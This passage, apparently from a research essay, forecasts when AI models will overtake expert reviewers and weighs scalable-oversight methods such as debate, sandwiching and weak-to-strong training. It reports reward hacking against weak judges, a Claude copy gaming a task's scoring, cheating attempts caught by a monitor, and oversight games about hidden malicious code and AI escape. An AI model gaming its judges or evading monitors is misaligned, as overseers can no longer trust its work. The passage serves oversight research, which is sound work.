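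|---|---|---|---|
| 65%, full question set | January 2025 | October 2024 | December 2024 (o1) |
| 70%, OpenAI's experts | May 2025 | December 2024 | December 2024 (o1) |
| 81%, original checkers | January 2026 | May 2025 | March 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

The plain line's estimates were all one to ten months late. Its 95% range for the 70% baseline, January to October 2025, included neither o1's release nor September 2024, when OpenAI first reported that o1 had beaten its experts. The line with a floor was off by about two months at most, and its range for the same baseline, from the end of August 2024 to August 2025, included both dates.

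Part of that accuracy was luck. Without GPT-4's score, the second fit would have predicted February 2025 for the 70% baseline. Choosing the right correction is also easier when the outcome is known, although a careful forecaster in 2024 would have known that the test had four options.

Including the floor also makes the later trend look steadier. Between June 2024 and July 2025, the best score rose from 54% to 87%. On the plain scale, progress was twice as fast as in the year before, which could be mistaken for a breakthrough from reasoning models such as o1. With the floor included, it was about 15% faster. Much of the apparent acceleration came from scores moving away from the guessing level, near which even a large gain in knowledge adds few points.

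This back-test covers only the answering crossover. It suggests that the method can predict the date of a crossover six months ahead to within a few months, given a good year of data and a curve that suits the test.

### How the estimate goes wrong

Correction rates may fall over time. Suppose that in the invented case the easy errors disappear first, and c drops by two percentage points a month. The break-even point then falls as the model improves, and the two meet after a little over two months instead of four. To check for this, researchers can compare how often reviewers correct errors that the newest model still makes with how often they correct errors that only older models made. If reviewers correct the newest model's errors less often, researchers should expect c to keep falling.

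Experts can also improve, particularly with help from AI, as weather forecasters did each time their models got better. If a good assistant raised c from 0.30 to 0.45 without changing h, the crossover in the invented example would be 8 months away instead of 4. Retesting the same reviewers every few months would show whether their skill is rising or falling.

A saturated test can make progress seem to slow. The usual sign of saturation is a cluster of leading models whose scores differ by less than the margin of error. On There's An AI For That, the six best GPQA Diamond scores from December 2025 to April 2026 were all between 93.2% and 94.4%. LLM Reference's *GPQA* gives 96.4% for the best model in October, from Epoch AI's own test. Allowing for guessing, progress between July 2025 and that result was about 40% slower than in the year before. Progress on these questions may really have slowed,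 but a few faulty questions would produce the same pattern.

Saturation also makes estimates depend more on the analyst's choices. As METR's older task set ran out of hard tasks, fitting alternative curves lowered recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the public tasks lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because of a few research-engineering tasks.

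Models may do better on test questions than on real work because test questions are often easier to score. Agents, for example, have lower detection rates on private code. Suppose a model is right on 90% of test questions but only 75% of the cases that reviewers see. If its log-odds of being right rise by 0.10 a month, it will need about 11 months to reach 90% on those cases. An organisation can measure its own gap by scoring a random sample of its work before and after review.

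The trend can also speed up or slow down, and successive new scores then fall on the same side of the line. On GPQA, o1 scored about 13 points above the plain line's prediction for its release date. One such gap could be due to chance or a fault in the curve, but a second or third would be a good reason to fit the recent scores separately.

### The record of forecasts about AI progress

Among trends that have changed speed, time horizons have the longest record. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that they had doubled every 7 months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every 4 months in 2024. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. A forecast starting from one hour in March 2025 and using the 7-month figure would have predicted about 7 hours by November 2026. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours by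 then, though on a newer set of tasks.

On 14 January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon of any AI model at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. The best model's time horizon was then about five hours. Within weeks, METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra judged the forecast much too low and guessed that the longest time horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year.

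The revision may have been the worse forecast. In November, METR reported 27 hours, which is close to Cotra's original median and far below 100. The November tasks were new and harder, so the figures may not be comparable. The February measurement was also very uncertain, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. A single high score from a nearly saturated test was probably too little evidence for such a large change.

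Progress may still be accelerating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up AI research at the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) In the invented case, an acceleration in that range would shorten the time to the crossover from 4 months to between about 1.3 and 3 months.

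Outsiders can't check much of this assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that a naive extrapolation would imply superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Running the simulation with both the recent slope and a faster one is a safer way to date a crossover than assuming either.

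A forecaster who has no trend for law should be reluctant to borrow one from coding. Epoch AI found acceleration in three measures of AI progress, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train on the results. It warns that fields where answers are harder to verify may not have had the same speed-up.

### The case against extrapolating

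In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that extrapolations from benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do at work. He compares them with data OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. He extrapolates from benchmark trends that the best model on 1 September 2026 should complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. That horizon is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

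If this is right, a crossover date based on a benchmark could be years too early for ordinary work. Part of the difference may come from requests nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of real requests are impossible because something essential is missing, a model has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. That would shorten its measured horizon a lot. But impossible requests seem unlikely to explain a factor of more than 100, and people who use AI at work have to deal with them too.

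In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticizes the human baseline in METR's comparison. METR based its task times on about three people per task, recruited largely through its staff's contacts and paid by the hour. METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than these recruits on tasks from METR's own code. On the messiest half of the tasks in the original study, which are closest to real work, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time.

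The usual reply is that such errors shift every horizon by the same factor and so don't change the trend. Witkin answers that the errors probably differ between short and long tasks, which would change the trend too. A later reanalysis by ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time barely changed, but it could not test for one important bias, which is that stronger people may have worked on the harder tasks. The reanalysis therefore weakens Witkin's objection to the trend, but the objection to the horizons themselves is still strong.

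In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) makes the more basic criticism that AI capability has no good unit, because one more point on a benchmark can mean a small improvement on one part of the scale and a huge one on another. Without a good unit, nobody can say whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

Log-odds don't solve that problem in general, since they may not rise in a straight line. But we can date a review crossover without a scale for capability, because review stops helping at a particular ratio of right to wrong answers, and anyone with a sound answer key can count both. Lewis's criticism applies to how the ratio moves from today's value to the break-even point, so it matters little if the crossover is two months away but a lot if it is five years away.

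These criticisms are most damaging to forecasts that use a public benchmark to make claims about a whole profession. A hospital can avoid most of them by scoring the model's answers on its own cases before and after expert review. It then wouldn't have to guess how the test relates to its work, though it would still have to guess how fast the model will improve.

### Estimates by field

Only a few fields have enough data to estimate even roughly when review stops helping. Nobody has measured c and h on GPQA, but the dermatology doctors scored about as well unaided in their field as OpenAI's experts did on GPQA, and the doctors' break-even point was 76%. If the science experts reviewed answers as well as the doctors did, their review stopped helping around December 2024, when o1 reached 76%. If they were selective enough to break even at 90%, their review would have helped until November 2025.

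The data on debt cases in Los Angeles include the assistant's accuracy and a rough break-even point. They cover only one model, so we can't use them to estimate how quickly accuracy is improving or when review will stop helping.

In the table, "by" before a date means the crossover had already happened by then, perhaps much earlier. A dash means the task itself is judging other people's work.

| Field and task | Answering crossover | Judging crossover | Review crossover |
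|---|---|---|---|
| Science: doctoral-level multiple choice | September 2024 (June 2024 to February 2025, depending on the baseline) | No estimate | December 2024 to November 2025, using assumed break-even points |
| Science: theoretical physics calculations | Probably by September 2026 | No estimate | No estimate |
| Science: faults in manuscripts | – | Probably by late 2026, against a typical paid reviewer in social science | No estimate |
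| Medicine: written cases | By 2024 for general doctors; by mid-2026 for specialists in two fields | No estimate | 2024 to 2026 |
| Medicine: lung pathology images | By 2026, on four tasks at one hospital | No estimate | By 2026, on the same tasks |
| Medicine: breast screening and patients seen in person | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate |
| Law: research questions | By July 2025 | No estimate | No estimate |
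| Law: paperwork in debt cases | By 2026, against law students | No estimate | Probably not reached with GPT-4.1; no estimate for newer models |
| Law: judicial decisions, contracts and advice | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate |
| Coding: self-contained tasks | By November 2026 | No estimate | No estimate |
| Coding: bugs in open-source projects | – | First half of 2026, if reviewers catch about half of the bugs | Probably after July 2026; no end date |
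| Coding: large private code bases | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate |
| Mathematics: well-defined open problems | By October 2026 | No estimate | Probably after October 2026 for proofs that software has not checked; no end date |

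## Deciding which oversight research to do first

Crossover dates can help people who develop new ways of supervising AI decide which to work on first. Before anyone relies on a method, its developers need to test it against answers known to be right. In many fields only experts can supply those answers, and their verdicts are a good standard only while they are more accurate than the model's. A method for such a field has to pass its tests before the model catches up with the experts.

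### What goes wrong after experts fall behind

An answer key with errors inflates the scores of methods that make the same errors, and this matters more as oversight methods improve. Suppose researchers compare two methods that help non-experts judge a model's legal advice, using an expert-written answer key that is right on 95% of the questions. If one method is right 80% of the time and the other 90%, and neither repeats the key's errors, the better method will score clearly higher.

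A few years later the model and the methods have improved, but the answer key is still only 95% right. One method reproduces the experts' verdicts exactly, including their mistakes, so it scores 100% although it is right 95% of the time. Another is right 99% of the time but scores about 94%. The test ranks the worse method higher, and researchers can't tell this from the scores.

The review crossover is a reasonable warning that this point is near. After the crossover, an expert who checks a model's answers produces an answer key no better than the answers themselves. Careful panels can stay reliable for longer, as the second look by TheoPhysEval's specialists suggests, so the crossover date is a deadline for answer keys from single reviewers and a softer one for panels.

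### Where researchers can still test a method later

The argument fails wherever something other than expert opinion can settle the answer. A proof checker will be as reliable in ten years as it is now, so researchers can test a method on proofs at any time. Programmers can run stronger tests on old code or wait for users to report bugs. In medicine, a biopsy or a year of follow-up can show who was right, although outcomes arrive slowly and treatment can hide what would have happened without it. Researchers can also use old questions that later events have settled, such as appeals that a higher court has since decided. The answer must have come out after the model's training data ends, because otherwise the model may remember it.

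Researchers can also plant errors, so that they know the right answer in advance. *Tampered ML* (2026) did this with pairs of proposals for machine-learning experiments that differed by a single flaw. Leading models missed the flaw in many pairs, and their verdicts depended on which proposal came first. They favoured specific and conventional proposals, even when the specific or conventional detail was the flaw. *Tampered ML* describes its accuracy figures as optimistic, because real proposals have several weaknesses at once and no sound version to compare them with.

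These exceptions cover most of mathematics, much of programming and part of medicine, but little of legal advice or of judging whether an AI agent is behaving honestly. In the last two fields, the argument mostly holds unless a method that works in mathematics can be trusted to work elsewhere.

### Sandwiching

The best-known design for such tests comes from Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Cotra focused on "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving health advice, for which nobody can write a simple rule for scoring answers. She proposed choosing a task on which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another, so that the model is sandwiched between them. The less capable group then has to train or steer the model as well as the more capable group could. For example, people who barely know French might try to train a translation model with only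 a dictionary and the model's own explanations.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned this into a procedure:

1. Non-experts use an oversight method on the model until they are convinced that it performs well. They get no help from experts, including anything experts have written.
2. Experts then score the result and compare it with what their own careful supervision would have achieved.
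3. The researchers improve the method and repeat the experiment, aiming for one that works on the first attempt without any expert feedback.

Keeping the experts out until the end matters because the experiment imitates a situation in which no expert will know better than the model.

The first test by Bowman and colleagues was a simpler version. Participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant and then answered 100 multiple-choice questions, either from specialised exams or about a long story they had five minutes to read. The researchers used existing answer keys instead of experts. People with the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they had without it. But there were only five people per task, and the researchers left out one from each group who had done far better unaided than the rest (84% against 57% on the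 exam questions). The results are better evidence that such experiments are feasible than of how well chatting works as oversight.

Sandwiching weakens the case for hurrying, because the experts only need to outperform the model being tested. When the newest model overtakes tax lawyers, researchers can keep experimenting with an older one that the lawyers still beat. But an older model may make cruder mistakes, and a method that exposes those might miss the more convincing mistakes of newer models.

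### Critiques from another model

In the simplest method, a second model lists possible faults in an answer, so the judge no longer has to find them but still has to decide which are real. OpenAI's CriticGPT worked this way in 2024.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested when a critic helps, using weaker models as judges of code and logic puzzles. In three of five pairings of models, the critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights right and wrong answers equally, and the judge approved wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings. It helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the criticism instead of summarising it. Letting both sides reply added nothing measurable, so one critique gave most of the benefit without the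 extra rounds. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but both conditions are easy to test before using a critic.

A critic may not need to be stronger than the model it criticises. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a strong model's score rose from 71.67% to 75.00% when it revised its answers after reading a weaker model's critiques. However, the worst critiques left the strong model slightly below its unaided score on GPQA Diamond with 16 attempts per question.

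If critiques become too technical to judge, another model could criticise the critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes that judging a critique is easier than writing one, and that the same holds at each further level. It reports experiments with people and with models that support this. The idea would fail on a question where the dispute at every level depends on the same fact and the judge can't check it.

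### Debate

In debate, a method Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. The method assumes that a false claim is harder to defend than to attack, and that the judge can follow the argument and will change their mind when they should.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate helps people correct their judgments, using 507 people in five experiments. The topics were scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In the main experiment, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve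 (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

Debate therefore moved these people toward the right answers but did not make them good judges. The percentages imply about 92 participants in the main experiment, so 57.6% is not clearly better than a coin toss. Weighted voting among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions that the debate had not covered, but the rise (from 50.6% to 58.4%) could easily be chance. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that chance could explain.

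Debate may be more useful in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge approved, and its accuracy fell as its reward rose. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise solutions. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two results.

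The peak was only two points higher, but accuracy after the peak matters more. In a field without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop training, so a method whose accuracy stays near its peak is much safer than one whose accuracy peaks and then declines. The result depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think a critic would probably learn to exploit the judge by default. No people judged these debates, and human judges might have different weaknesses that call for different limits.

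### Breaking a task into parts

Decomposition splits a task into pieces small enough for a person to judge. A reviewer who can't assess a whole merger agreement might still be able to confirm that two clauses use the same definition. This assumes that the reviewer can judge each part and that correct parts add up to a correct whole.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to help non-experts specify a website. A model turned a vague request into a tree of small decisions, and the user chose or ranked options at each one. In the most favourable comparison, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the final specification met 55.4% of the intended requirements, compared with 35.9% after an ordinary conversation. Gemini's own coding tool met 46.4% without asking the user anything, and with Claude Sonnet 4.5 the tree added only about two points to what Claude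 Code achieved. A model simulated most of the users, and it may answer questions more patiently than people do.

Xu and colleagues gave real people subtasks from questions on which an AI had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 10 points on fact-finding, 25 on long documents and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam, but did not rise on three tests of detecting deception. In those tests, the AI had divided each conversation by subject, which probably removed the clues about whether someone was lying. The groups of questions were small, but the pattern is plausible because dishonesty often shows only when a reader compares different parts of a conversation.

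### Training a strong model on weak labels

Weak-to-strong training tries to get good results from poor supervision. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the procedure that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023. Researchers train a small model on correct answers, use its imperfect answers to train a large model, and separately train another copy of the large model on correct answers. They then calculate

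performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

where the student is the large model trained on the weak answers and the ceiling is the copy trained on correct ones. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. The small model stands in for a human supervisor. The method assumes that the large model already has much of the relevant knowledge, and that it will learn the task from its teacher without also learning the teacher's mistakes.

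The highest figure comes from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Two researchers spent seven days improving earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small open models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. Their best method recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding. Their second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, it found no statistically significant improvement.

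Other work suggests why success in one setting may not last. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger improvements when the teacher was closer in size to the student. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the teacher labeled images unlike those it had learned from, and the student was less accurate than its teacher in 11 of 19 tests. Experts judging unfamiliar work from a stronger model would be in a similar position. Their mistakes may also be more consistent than a small model's, and so easier for a student to learn.

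### Specialists who only rule answers out

Partitioned supervision needs less from each expert. A cardiologist who can't name a patient's disease may still be confident that the heart is not the cause. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama show how to measure a model's accuracy from such judgements. For each multiple-choice question, the researchers pick one of the K options at random and ask the relevant specialist whether it is right. If the specialist rules it out, they record whether the model avoided that option. Then

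estimated accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

where q is the share of questions on which the model avoided the option that the specialist ruled out. With four options, a model that avoids it 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.90 − 2, or 70%.

Each such judgement carries less information than a full answer. At 70% accuracy with four options, an equally precise estimate requires about 3.9 times as many judgements as full answers. On GPQA, 120 judgements gave an estimate of 59.2%, close to the 59.5% from the full answer key, but the standard deviation was about 9 points, compared with 4 for 120 full answers.

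Yin and colleagues generated the specialists' judgements from known answers, so the judgements contained no mistakes. Real specialists do make mistakes, and the formula magnifies them. If a model is right 90% of the time and 2% of the options that specialists rule out are correct, the estimate of its accuracy falls to about 85%. The method therefore works best where specialists almost never reject a right answer, and researchers would have to confirm that while they still can.

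### How success falls as the gap grows

Most of these results come from one or two gaps in ability between judge and model. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how success changes with the gap. They had models of different strength play four games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent, and rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess:

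probability that the guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's score − guard's score) / 400))

A guard 400 Elo points behind in a game wins about 9% of the time. But a gap in general ability doesn't necessarily produce the same gap in a particular game, because general ability helps some roles more than others. In debate, it helped judges but barely helped debaters. In a game about hiding malicious code, it helped attackers more than guards.

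Engels and colleagues then calculated what would happen if a trusted model supervised a slightly stronger one, which then supervised the next. Smaller steps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. Three stages that each succeed 80% of the time succeed together only 51% of the time. With the best number of stages, and a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the chances of success were:

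| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (finding the hidden killer in a group) | 13.5% |
| Detecting malicious code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI's escape in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The chances of successful oversight fall further as the capability gap between overseer and model grows. These results come from simple games between models from 2025 or earlier, and pretending to escape is very different from escaping, so the percentages are weak evidence about any real system. The decline is more useful, because passing a test at a small gap shows only how well a method works at that gap, and the gap will widen as models improve and unaided people do not. Researchers should therefore test each method at several gaps and plot how quickly it gets worse.

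### Scoring a field

Four quantities determine how urgent it is to start work on a field: the projected crossover, whether an independent check exists, the harm from missed errors, and the time needed to build and validate a method. They combine into the expected cost of waiting d months:

cost of waiting = H × (1 − v) × P(m < T < m + d)

H is the harm from missed errors, measured on any scale shared by all fields, and v is the share of test questions that an independent check could settle later. The method takes m months, and T is the unknown number of months until the crossover. The last term is the probability that the experts would still be ahead at the end of a project that starts now, but not at the end of one that starts d months later.

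Suppose a method needs 12 months, the median estimate for the crossover is 18 months away, and there is a one-in-ten chance that it comes within 8. If the uncertainty has a typical skewed shape (a lognormal distribution), a project that starts today has a 26% chance of finishing after the crossover. Waiting six months raises that chance to 50%, so the work should start now, even though the median seems to leave six months to spare.

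The table compares this field with two others that have the same relative uncertainty and also need 12 months of work.

| Median time to crossover | Finished in time if work starts now | If it starts in six months | Lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14% | 4% | 10 points |
| 18 months | 74% | 50% | 24 points |
| 60 months | 99% | 97% | 2 points |

Delay does the most damage in the middle field, because in the nearest one the project would probably finish too late anyway, and in the farthest there is time to wait. The share of questions that an independent check could settle matters just as much. If H is 10, the loss from waiting in the middle field is 1.9 on this scale when a check could settle 20% of the questions, and 0.12 when a proof checker could settle 95% of them.

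Researchers can often reduce the risk by collecting expert answers first. If that takes three months, the chance that the crossover comes before they finish is below 1% in the middle field and about 14% in the field nearest to crossover. They can then use the stored answers to score any later method, but only on questions with a fixed answer. They can't use an expert's grade for one legal memo to score a different memo that a new method produces, so for open-ended work they need experts who are still ahead of the models when the method is ready.

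The next table applies the four criteria to six kinds of work. The crossover estimates are based on measurements where these exist. The entries for harm, time and priority are rough judgements that a reader could reasonably change.

| Work | Review crossover | Independent check | Harm from missed errors | Time needed | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | Passed for checking steps | Proof checker | Usually low | Months | Low, though a good place to try methods out |
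| Bugs in open-source code | Probably after July 2026 | Tests and later bug reports | High in some software | Months | Medium |
| Written medical cases | 2024 to 2026 | Scans, biopsies and follow-up | High | A year or more | Medium, using outcomes instead of doctors' verdicts |
| Contracts and legal advice | No estimate | Later rulings, for a small share | Moderate to high | A year or more | High, starting with c and h |
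| Designs for AI research | No estimate | Planted flaws and repeat experiments | High | About a year | High |
| AI systems' own behaviour | No estimate | Models with planted faults | Very high | Unknown | Highest |

If a field has no estimate of when expert reviewers will stop improving on AI models, that is a reason to measure it soon, because that point could be near or far away. The independent check should also come from the field itself, because success in other fields is weak evidence. Decomposition helped with long documents but not with deception, and one weak-to-strong method helped with mathematics but harmed coding.

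### Three other ways to choose

A simpler rule, which needs no estimate of harm, is to start with the field whose crossover comes first. But this can direct research to fields where it is already too late to help, as in the six-month case. It also favours fields where researchers need experts least. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If models advance fastest where answers are easy to check, the earliest crossovers will tend to come in fields where a machine or a later outcome can replace the expert reviewer.

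Others might start with the fields that are hardest to check, because a missed chance there is permanent. But the same gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks suggests that experts in those fields will stay ahead for longer, which weakens the case for starting there. A more basic problem is that researchers can't test a method when the experts disagree about the answers, as they often did when rating mental-health responses and criticisms of papers. In such fields, researchers first need to find the questions on which experts do agree.

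The third option is to start with judging AI behaviour, such as whether a model is deceiving its users or whether an AI-run experiment supports its conclusion. Mistakes in these judgements can undermine oversight of everything else, including research on oversight. Anthropic expects that if AI can generate and test ideas cheaply, evaluating the results could become the main bottleneck in alignment research. In its own experiment, for example, one copy of Claude noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the weak teacher. The researchers caught this and disqualified the entry, but the task had a single clear score, which may have made the problem easier to spot.

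In later work, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 correct faults such as deception and sycophancy in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on Anthropic's tests, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records from the wider set of experiments. The test results are good evidence that a weaker model can reduce a stronger model's faults when researchers know how to measure them. Anthropic acknowledges that some faults are too rare or too new for any test to exist, and those are the faults a judge would most need to recognise.

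Work on judging AI behaviour should probably come first, with legal advice and research design close behind. People still seem to have something to add in this area. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, deception was an area where people were right and the model wrong relatively often. It is also where decomposition didn't help the raters in the study by Xu and colleagues. The argument against starting with AI behaviour is that nobody can reliably check what a model is really trying to do, so researchers have to build models with known faults and hope that natural faults look similar.

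### What to store while experts are still ahead

Whatever order researchers choose, they can save evidence now that nobody could recreate later:

- **Answers that experts have settled carefully**, with their reasons and sources, so that a later reader can find out why an answer was wrong as well as that it was.
- **Each expert's verdict before any discussion**, not just the majority's. If a later outcome proves a lone dissenter right, the record shows which kinds of expert to trust on which questions.
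- **The counts behind c and h**, item by item, with the model's answer, the expert's unaided answer and the final answer after review.
- **The older models themselves**, where their developers allow it, so that sandwiching experiments can continue with a model that experts still beat.

Researchers should keep the answers private, because a test is worthless if the model has seen the answers in training. They should also hold back some questions that no method has yet used, since repeated testing on the same set gradually fits a method to that set.

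The counts for c are the most urgent to collect, because models make fewer errors to review as they improve. Estimating a correction rate of about 30% to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 80 wrong answers. A model that is right 90% of the time produces that many in 800 answers, and one that is right 98% of the time in about 4,000. At ten minutes per answer, the expert time needed rises from about 130 hours to nearly 700.
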